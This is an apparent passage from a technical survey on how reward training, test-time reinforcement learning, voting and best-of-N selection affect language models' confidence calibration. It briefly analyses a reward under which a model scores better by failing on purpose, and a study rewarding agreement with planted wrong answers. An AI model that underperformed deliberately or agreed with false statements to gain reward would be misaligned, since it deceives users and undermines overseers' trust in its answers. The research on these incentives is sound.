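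This model never stated a confidence during training, so it could not be rewarded for stating a high one. Its higher stated confidence must therefore be a side effect of the weight changes. In the experiments by Leng and colleagues, by contrast, the reward model scored responses that included a stated confidence, and gave higher scores when that confidence was high.

Prompting the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence had a smaller effect than changing the reward. The prompt lowered ECE from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on the other datasets, while RLCR without that analysis achieved 0.09 and 0.26.

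RLCR's theorem describes the best possible outcome, which training may not reach. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) finds in a theoretical analysis that the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict. Its proposed method separates the two objectives and matches the accuracy of ordinary GRPO with better calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies another obstacle, which is that models tend to output only a few different confidence numbers, so reinforcement learning has little chance to reward the others. An extra round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning improved calibration and discrimination with all five training methods tested.

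### Rewards that encourage wrong answers

The size of the calibration penalty matters. With a Brier penalty multiplied by $k$, the expected reward for an answer with a calibrated confidence of $p$ is

$$p - k\,p(1-p)$$

A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence always scores 0. If the model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, a real attempt scores 0.09 on average when $k = 1$ but −0.12 when $k = 2$, so under the larger penalty the model scores better by failing on purpose. Without a reward for correctness, deliberate failure always scores at least as well as trying.

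*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects. Training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Brier score alone reduced its accuracy to almost zero. On HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, the $k = 2$ reward gave 53.0% accuracy on easy questions and 9.6% on hard ones, compared with 62.7% and 21.0% for a reward for correctness alone. But the $k = 2$ reward made little difference on one set of maths problems.

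Tan and colleagues also compared rewards that penalise overconfidence and underconfidence to different degrees. Training for correctness alone produced the most overconfident models, while the RLCR reward ($k = 1$) produced good calibration. This trend appeared across three models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, except in one combination where many responses had an invalid format.

### A reward for agreeing with false statements

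Training toward a bad reward doesn't always damage calibration measurably. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers, with a bonus for language that sounded certain. ECE, calculated from the probabilities of the answer letters on 1,000 MMLU questions, was 0.097 before training, 0.099 after neutral fine-tuning on correct answers, and 0.103 after training for agreement.

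Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.38 against the original model and 0.41 against neutral fine-tuning), so the experiment does not demonstrate the "collapse" in the paper's title. It also doesn't rule out an effect, because the intervention was weak. The KL penalty kept the model close to its starting point, training lasted only 750 steps, and the original model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. Sahoo did not measure stated confidence, which the bonus for language expressing certainty might have affected more.

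### Test-time reinforcement learning

Test-time reinforcement learning lies between training and search. It updates the weights, but it does so on the test questions themselves and without knowing their answers:

1. Sample many responses to each test question.
2. Take the most common final answer as a provisional label.
3. Reward the responses that give this answer and update the weights.
4. Repeat with the updated model.

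The reward is agreement with the majority, so training raises agreement confidence directly. Suppose half of a model's responses give the leading answer and each round of training triples that answer's odds. Its share rises from 50% to 75%, then 90%, then 96%, whether or not the answer is right. If leading answers like this are right half the time, agreement confidence is calibrated at the start and 46 percentage points too high after three rounds.

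Wang and colleagues separate two sources of error in a majority vote. The model may favour a wrong answer, or a small sample may miss the answer it favours. More samples reduce only the second error. If there are two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time, a majority vote is wrong 75% of the time with 11 samples and about 98% of the time with 101. They note that such a vote can look highly reliable, and that its error is generally impossible to detect without outside information.

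Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems during this kind of training. Over three models and two sets of maths problems, 44.5% of problems were already solved and stayed that way, 21.6% lost accuracy, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. The results varied widely between models on MATH-500:

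| Model | Problems that lost accuracy | Problems newly solved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Average accuracy concealed these losses. For the Llama model it rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, because gains on other problems outweighed them.

Lin and colleagues then examined the problems that the Llama model ended up getting wrong. Early in training, the right answer won the vote on these problems about 58% of the time, but by the final third it almost never did. Some of this decline is a selection effect, because problems the model ended up getting right were excluded. Still, the result shows that training can turn a narrow majority for the right answer into a firm consensus on a wrong one.

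Before accuracy drops, the majority answer changes often at first, then settles as a consensus forms. Lin and colleagues use this pattern as a warning sign to weaken or skip risky updates, which reduced the share of problems that lost accuracy from 60.2% to 28.0% for the Llama model.

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses the model's own confidence as the reward. This also works for long free-form answers, where there is no majority answer to count. But once confidence is the training target, a rise in confidence is no longer independent evidence that answers have improved.

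### Learning calibration from answer frequencies

TTCL (test-time calibration learning), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, adds a confidence target to test-time reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 32 times and states a confidence $c_i$ each time. Responses with the majority answer still earn a reward for correctness. Each response also has a separate reward for its stated confidence:

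$$r_i^{\text{cal}} = -(c_i - s_i)^2$$

where $s_i$ is the share of responses that give the same final answer. The correctness reward updates only the reasoning and answer tokens, and the calibration reward updates only the confidence tokens.

Without a safeguard, the confidence targets would rise as the model's answers converged, and the model might end up giving the same wrong answer every time with confidence near 100%. TTCL therefore takes its targets from a stored distribution that starts with the original model's answers and changes by only 1% per pass through the data. After ten passes, the original answer shares still make up 90% of the target. In effect, TTCL trains the model to state roughly the agreement confidence it had before training.

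The results for Qwen3-4B include maths problems and, in the last two rows, factual questions:

| Question set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 80.6% | 86.6% | 0.155 | 0.029 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.4% | 28.3% | 0.739 | 0.065 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.3% | 20.4% | 0.807 | 0.261 |
| Natural Questions | 8.6% | 10.6% | 0.859 | 0.155 |
| HotpotQA | 9.6% | 10.1% | 0.831 | 0.367 |

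Good calibration depended on the fractional target. When Zhang and colleagues instead treated the majority answer as right and every other answer as wrong, for both accuracy and confidence, ECE on AIME 2024 was 0.595 rather than 0.065, although accuracy was similar (26.7% against 28.3%). When they dropped the confidence reward and kept only the majority-vote reward, accuracy held up but calibration was much worse.

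TTCL also helped when earlier calibration training failed to transfer. After RLCR training on maths, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.100 on AIME 2024 but 0.730 on Natural Questions. Applying TTCL to Natural Questions, without labels, lowered its ECE there to 0.290.

Zhang and colleagues prove that TTCL's calibration loss differs from the ideal one by at most twice the average gap between an answer's share and its true chance of being right. The guarantee is therefore weak where a model repeats the same mistakes, which may explain the remaining error on HotpotQA. Their main comparison covers four other label-free methods but not the original model's answer shares. A system could report those shares as its confidence, so it is unclear how much of the improvement requires training.

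### Which findings apply to frozen models

Training findings that follow from the tilt or the vote should also hold at test time. With a small β, the answer shares from QAlign or from an exponentially weighted vote can collapse onto one answer, as preference-trained probabilities do. A wrong majority is equally misleading in a frozen model. But a frozen model does not learn from its own votes, so a 60% majority stays near 60% no matter how many independent samples the system draws.

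Training effects that depend on changed weights should not appear with best-of-N, which leaves the weights fixed. Best-of-N cannot alter the probabilities of the answer letters for a given prompt, or lower the entropy of the first token when the base model generates freely. Searching on one set of questions also cannot change the model's answers to another, so the rise in ECE from 0.40 to 0.46 outside HotpotQA after training has no direct counterpart in test-time search.

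Selection can raise stated confidence only as far as the numbers the base model already writes. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the untrained model stated about 93% on average, so selection could have added at most 7 percentage points. If a search raised accuracy by more than that, ECE would fall, as it did on HotpotQA after training, even if the stated numbers became less informative.

Some calibration remedies from reward training transfer to test-time search better than others. A system cannot use RLCR's reward to choose among answers at inference, because computing it requires knowing the right answer. Developers can use temperature scaling and a separate correctness classifier with a frozen model, because neither changes the base model. They would need to fit both to answers chosen by the same search the system uses at inference, as they would a map from scores to probabilities.

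## Experiments that measure calibration after selection

No study appears to have reported ECE, Brier score or AUROC on the same questions before and after a reward model selected the answers. Experiments on best-of-N, QAlign, guided decoding and TPO have mostly measured accuracy, reward or win rate. A few studies come close by measuring the accuracy of the highest-scoring answers or the reliability of a majority vote. Others select answers using the model's own confidence instead of a reward score, which tests how useful that confidence is for selection.

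### Accuracy of the highest-scoring answers

*Certified by Abstention* provides the most direct evidence on score confidence. Cut-offs fitted to ordinary samples usually let too many errors through under best-of-32 selection. The paper tested particular cut-offs, so its results don't show how large the calibration error was across the whole range of scores.

Most other calibration figures for reward models describe ordinary responses. Ma and colleagues, for example, average the Brier score over all problem-response pairs, but best-of-N depends on only a small part of that average. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that about half of the answers best-of-64 returns come from the top 1% of the base model's responses to a question. Suppose score confidence is 0.30 too high for that top 1% and exact for the other 99%. If the two groups fall in separate bins, ECE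 is 0.003 for ordinary samples and 0.14 after best-of-64.

Gui and colleagues measured how accuracy changes with a response's score rank, using 32 responses per prompt and 65 combinations of task and reward model. The highest-ranked responses did badly only in rare cases, all of them in code generation.

In another experiment, reward models scored 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem, with and without being given the question. When one of them, Tulu, was given the question, the accuracy of the selected answers showed no clear decline as the number of candidates grew. Without the question, accuracy peaked at four candidates and was 6.0 percentage points lower at 256. The 1% of answers that Tulu scored highest were 5.4 points more accurate than average with the question, but 3.1 points less accurate than average without it.

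These results suggest that the top-scoring answers are usually at least as accurate as ordinary ones. They do not show whether a confidence of 0.9 means 90% accuracy, because the analysis uses only the order of the scores.

### Agreement after a vote

Majority voting is also a form of selection, and researchers have measured its calibration more often. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) compared ways of choosing the response that best represents the consensus. On short answers, the proposed method had an ECE close to that of ordinary voting, but a rival method, WUCS, was very poorly calibrated. The selection rule can therefore affect calibration even without a reward model.

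High agreement among samples is much less reliable on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports that on graduate-level science questions where at least 80% of samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 50% for a smaller "nano" model.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting over the samples raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and Llama-3-8B's from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. In the group of questions with the highest agreement between samples, the vote was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Llama's votes were more accurate in its lowest-agreement group than in its highest, although these groups contain few questions.

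Some overconfidence comes from reporting the winning answer's share of the votes as its confidence. Suppose a model guesses among four answers, each with a probability of 25%. With four samples, the leading answer gets 53% of the votes on average but is right only 25% of the time. With 64 samples, its average share falls to about 31%, so chance explains little of the error in Bahuguna's high-agreement votes. In those cases, the model must have strongly favoured a wrong answer.

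### Selecting by stated confidence

Damani and colleagues tested whether the confidence stated by their RLCR model could replace a reward model. They trained the model on HotpotQA and averaged its accuracy over seven question sets. One rule selected the response with the highest stated confidence, and another weighted each response's vote by its stated confidence. The weighted vote was more accurate than a plain vote, the highest-confidence rule and two rules based on the likelihood of the text.

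Damani and colleagues measured calibration in a separate experiment, without selecting among answers. The RLCR model writes an answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty, then a confidence. They kept the answer fixed, sampled $K$ new analyses and averaged the resulting confidences. The Brier score improved only modestly as $K$ grew.

A short calculation shows why the gain is limited. If the confidences for one answer have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected Brier score of the average $\bar q$ is

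$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar q - z)^2\big] = (\mu - z)^2 + \frac{s^2}{K}$$

Averaging removes only the second term. With $s = 0.1$, the Brier score can fall by at most 0.01, however many analyses the model writes. Damani and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the confidence scores was low for most answers, so there was little noise to remove. If the model is consistently overconfident about an answer, $\mu$ is too high and averaging does not lower it.

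*Decision System Engineering* (2026) shows that the optimiser's curse also applies to repeated judgements of a single item, so reporting the highest of several confidences would be worse. With eight ratings and a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest rating exceeds the mean by 0.14 on average.

Damani and colleagues also checked whether a model's confidences were consistent with each other. If only one answer can be right, the confidences in the different answers should add up to no more than 1. A model that gives one answer a confidence of 0.8 and another 0.7 must be overconfident in at least one of them. For the RLCR model, the total was close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar question sets. This check doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a system could run it on its candidates before selecting one.

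### Self-Calibration and GrACE

Two methods train a model to give better confidence estimates and then use them to select answers. Self-Calibration, from Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*, works without correct answers:

1. Sample several responses to each training question.
2. Ask the model whether each response is correct, and record the probability of "Yes" as its confidence.
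3. Group the responses by final answer. For each group, divide the sum of its confidences by the sum for all responses.
4. Train the model so that its probability of "Yes" matches this share, while also training it on the responses with high shares.

The training target is a weighted agreement confidence, so a model that repeats a mistake learns to be confident in it. The method also changes the model's parameters. At inference, the system can use the confidences to weight a vote among responses, or it can stop sampling at the first response whose confidence exceeds a chosen threshold.

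The study reports ECE and AUROC for single responses, and accuracy for selected answers. For voting, the researchers used the same 16 responses per question with confidences from the original model and from the trained one. The table shows results for two question sets not used in training, Object Counting and ARC-Challenge (school science questions).

| Model and question set | ECE, original to trained | AUROC, original to trained | Plain vote | Vote weighted by original confidence | Vote weighted by trained confidence |
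|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Object Counting | 0.279 to 0.097 | 0.538 to 0.595 | 76.0% | 76.8% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge | 0.070 to 0.060 | 0.807 to 0.804 | 87.1% | 87.4% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Object Counting | 0.724 to 0.058 | 0.681 to 0.810 | 81.2% | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.552 to 0.101 | 0.642 to 0.783 | 91.2% | 90.5% | 90.8% |

Training greatly reduced Qwen's ECE but changed the accuracy of the weighted vote by only 0.3 to 0.4 points. On Object Counting, the original Qwen model's ECE equalled its accuracy of 72.4%, which means it gave almost every answer a confidence near zero. Such poor calibration does little harm to a weighted vote because only the relative confidences matter. Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the winner unchanged.

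*GrACE* (Zhang, Liu and Patras, 2025) adds a special token to the end of each response and uses the probability the model gives that token as the confidence score. To set the training targets, it first uses a simple classifier to estimate whether each response is correct. It then groups responses with similar estimates and uses each group's accuracy as the target.

For single responses on TriviaQA, a Llama-3.1-8B model with GrACE had an ECE of 0.059, a Brier score of 0.130 and an AUROC of 0.810. Using the likelihood of the response as the confidence score instead gave 0.157, 0.173 and 0.794. Weighting votes or deciding when to stop sampling with GrACE raised accuracy by 1.54% on average.

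Stopping at a confidence threshold also affects calibration. With a threshold of 0.8, every answer that stops the search has a confidence of at least 0.8, even if the model rejected many earlier attempts at the question. As with a pass-or-fail checker, an answer accepted after many rejections may be less reliable than an ordinary sample with the same confidence.

### Calibration across questions and choice within one

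Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of perfectly calibrated confidence that cannot be used to select an answer. A model gives two answers to one question, one of them right, and assigns each a confidence of 1/2. It gives three answers to another question, one of them right, and assigns each 1/3.

Half of the answers with confidence 1/2 are right, as are a third of those with confidence 1/3, so ECE is zero. Confidence is also lower on the harder question, which raises AUROC over all five answers to 0.58. But all the answers to a given question have the same confidence, so picking the most confident one is the same as picking at random.

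A model that is poorly calibrated over all its answers can also be well calibrated after selection. Suppose the same model gives every right answer a confidence of 0.95 and every wrong one 0.90. ECE over the five answers is 0.56 if the two values fall in different bins. But the most confident answer to each of the two questions is right, so ECE after selection is only 0.05. The benefit of selection and the calibration of the selected answers therefore cannot be inferred from calibration on ordinary answers.

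Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*. They define within-question discrimination as how often a right response has higher confidence than a wrong response to the same question. They also used each kind of confidence to weight votes. The last column shows how many fewer responses a weighted vote with ten samples needed than a plain vote of equal accuracy, averaged over nine models and four question sets.

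| Confidence | ECE | Within-question discrimination | Saving in responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Response probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

Of the four confidence methods, the one with the lowest ECE was the least useful for voting, while ranking the methods by within-question discrimination gave the correct order of usefulness. Taubenfeld and colleagues measured ECE after temperature scaling, so the values don't describe the models' original confidences. Even the best method ranked only 62.3% of pairs correctly, but this was enough to help when the vote combined many responses.

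Better calibration can accompany better selection. Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a Brier-based reward. On 100 very hard maths problems, training lowered ECE from 0.632 to 0.177, measured with a version that smooths over confidence values instead of binning them, and raised AUROC from 0.715 to 0.902. Using the trained model's confidence to select answers also worked better than a plain majority vote. Because training improved discrimination as well as calibration, the result does not show that calibration itself caused the gain.

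### Token confidence on hard questions

Bahuguna found a similar difference between comparisons across questions and within them. For each sampled answer from Qwen2.5-7B, he calculated a margin, which is the log-probability of the chosen letter minus that of the best alternative. Across all questions, right answers were 5.9 percentage points more likely than wrong ones to have a margin above 10. Among answers to the same question, the difference was −1.4 points, with a 95% interval from −5.0 to 2.2.

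The margins were also large. Among samples that disagreed with the most common answer to their question, the median margin was at least 20.4, or odds of more than 700 million to one in favour of the chosen letter. A model can therefore give several incompatible answers to one question, each with a token probability close to 1, so the reported probability would barely change whichever answer a reward model selected.

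On difficult coding problems, higher token confidence may even point the wrong way. Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling*, use a confidence measure based on the $K$ most probable tokens at each position:

$$c_t = -\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log P(v_{t,j}\mid x, y_{<t})$$

The measure is high when one token has nearly all the probability. It is 1.61 when five tokens each have a probability of 0.2, and 3.69 when one has 0.96 and the other four have 0.01 each. Researchers can compute its ECE only after converting it to a probability of being correct.

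Kong and colleagues averaged confidence over each response that GPT-OSS-120B wrote for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Right answers had higher confidence overall, but on problems that the model solved less than 20% of the time, wrong answers had a higher average (9.03) than right ones (8.79). Some wrong answers also had exceptionally high confidence, so a rule that picks the most confident answer is especially likely to choose them.

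The comparison pools answers to different hard problems. The right answers come disproportionately from the problems the model solves more often, so part of the reversal could reflect differences between problems. The reversal is still evidence against using average token confidence as a universal way to select answers.

Their alternative, consilience, rewards responses that start with low confidence and end with high confidence:

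$$S = C_{\text{final}} - \alpha\, C_{\text{initial}}$$

Here $C_{\text{initial}}$ and $C_{\text{final}}$ are averages over short stretches near the beginning and end, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for early confidence. Kong and colleagues interpret low initial confidence as a sign that the model is considering several approaches. Selecting responses by this score raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench to 69.7%, from 65.7% for a single response. The rule also favours responses with high final confidence, so it could raise reported token probability more than accuracy.

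### Confidence scores compared with learned scorers

*SCATR* (Shyamal, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) compared selecting answers by token confidence with selecting them by the score of a small network trained on whether answers were correct. The score is computed from the base model's internal activations at the last token of a response. In the main coding comparison, selecting by several measures of token confidence did only about as well as choosing at random. With 16 candidates per question, selecting by the network's score improved on the strongest confidence measure by up to 9.1 points in maths and up to 6.1 in coding.

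SCATR also did as well as a process reward model with 1.5 billion parameters in most tests, although its scorer has only a few million. The table gives the accuracy of the selected answers. The ± values are standard deviations over three training sets for the SCATR scorer.

| Base model and question set | Process reward model | SCATR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, HumanEval (coding) | 89.8% | 93.2 ± 0.6% |
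| GPT-OSS-20B, KodCode (coding) | 82.5% | 86.8 ± 0.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HumanEval (coding) | 60.4% | 59.3 ± 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MATH-500 | 79.2% | 80.4 ± 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AIME 2025 | 14.4% | 21.6 ± 5.5% |

The word "calibrated" in SCATR's full name refers to fitting the scorer on a small labelled set for each base model. The score itself probably does not equal the chance of being right, because the training loss gives right answers a weight of $w$, the number of wrong training answers divided by the number of right ones. If a response has probability $p$ of being right, the score $f$ that minimises this loss satisfies

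$$\frac{f}{1-f} = w\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose 80% of the training answers are right, so $w = 0.25$. A response with a 90% chance of being right gets a score of 0.69, and one with an 80% chance gets 0.50. The ranking is unchanged, so best-of-N picks the same answer. To use the score as confidence, one would need to divide its odds by $w$ and then check the calibration of the result on selected answers.

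### What can distort a before-and-after comparison

A direct measurement would still need careful controls. Suppose a base model answers half of its questions correctly. It states a confidence of 0.7 or 0.9 equally often, regardless of whether the answer is right. Best-of-N then raises accuracy to 70%. The change in ECE depends on where the confidence for the selected answer comes from:

| Answers and confidence | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
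|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers, original confidence | 50% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.350 | 0.5 |
| Selected answers, original confidence, which the selector ignores | 70% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.230 | 0.5 |
| Selected answers, original confidence, and the selector always picks 0.9 | 70% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.250 | 0.5 |
| Selected answers, and the model says 0.95 when asked again | 70% | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.273 | 0.5 |

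ECE and the Brier score improve in every case, even though confidence never helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When selection does not use confidence, ECE falls by 0.20 only because accuracy rises. Reporting mean confidence and accuracy separately would show this, as would the accuracy-matched comparisons that Yang and colleagues propose.

Asking for confidence again after selection changes how confidence is measured as well as which answer is evaluated. In the last row, ECE is 0.15 higher than if the system had kept the original confidence. Asking the same follow-up question about ordinary answers would isolate the effect of selection. If the model also gave those answers a confidence of 0.95, their ECE would be 0.45, so selection would have lowered ECE by 0.20, the same reduction as with the original confidence.

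Selecting for high confidence raises the reported confidence even if the model's statements are unchanged. This happens by design when a system returns its most confident answer. It can also happen by accident if the reward model's input includes the confidence statement, because reward models tend to give higher scores to answers with higher stated confidence.

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) analyses systems that act on an answer only if its reported confidence reaches a minimum. In these systems, best-of-N can worsen calibration even with a noiseless verifier if the true chance of success is below that minimum and the verifier never ranks a more confident report below a less confident one. For example, suppose an answer's true chance of being right is 0.5 and the system requires a confidence of 0.7. Choosing a report of 0.9 over one of 0.7 raises the squared gap between confidence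 and the true chance from 0.04 to 0.16.

In a controlled experiment, researchers would record every candidate answer's correctness, reward score and confidence before selecting any. They could then apply best-of-N to the same candidates at several values of N, using random selection as a baseline. For stated confidence, they would hide the number from the reward model in one condition and show it in another. Gui and colleagues already have 256 answers to each of their maths problems, with correctness labels and scores from four reward models, so the experiment would mainly require adding a confidence for each answer.
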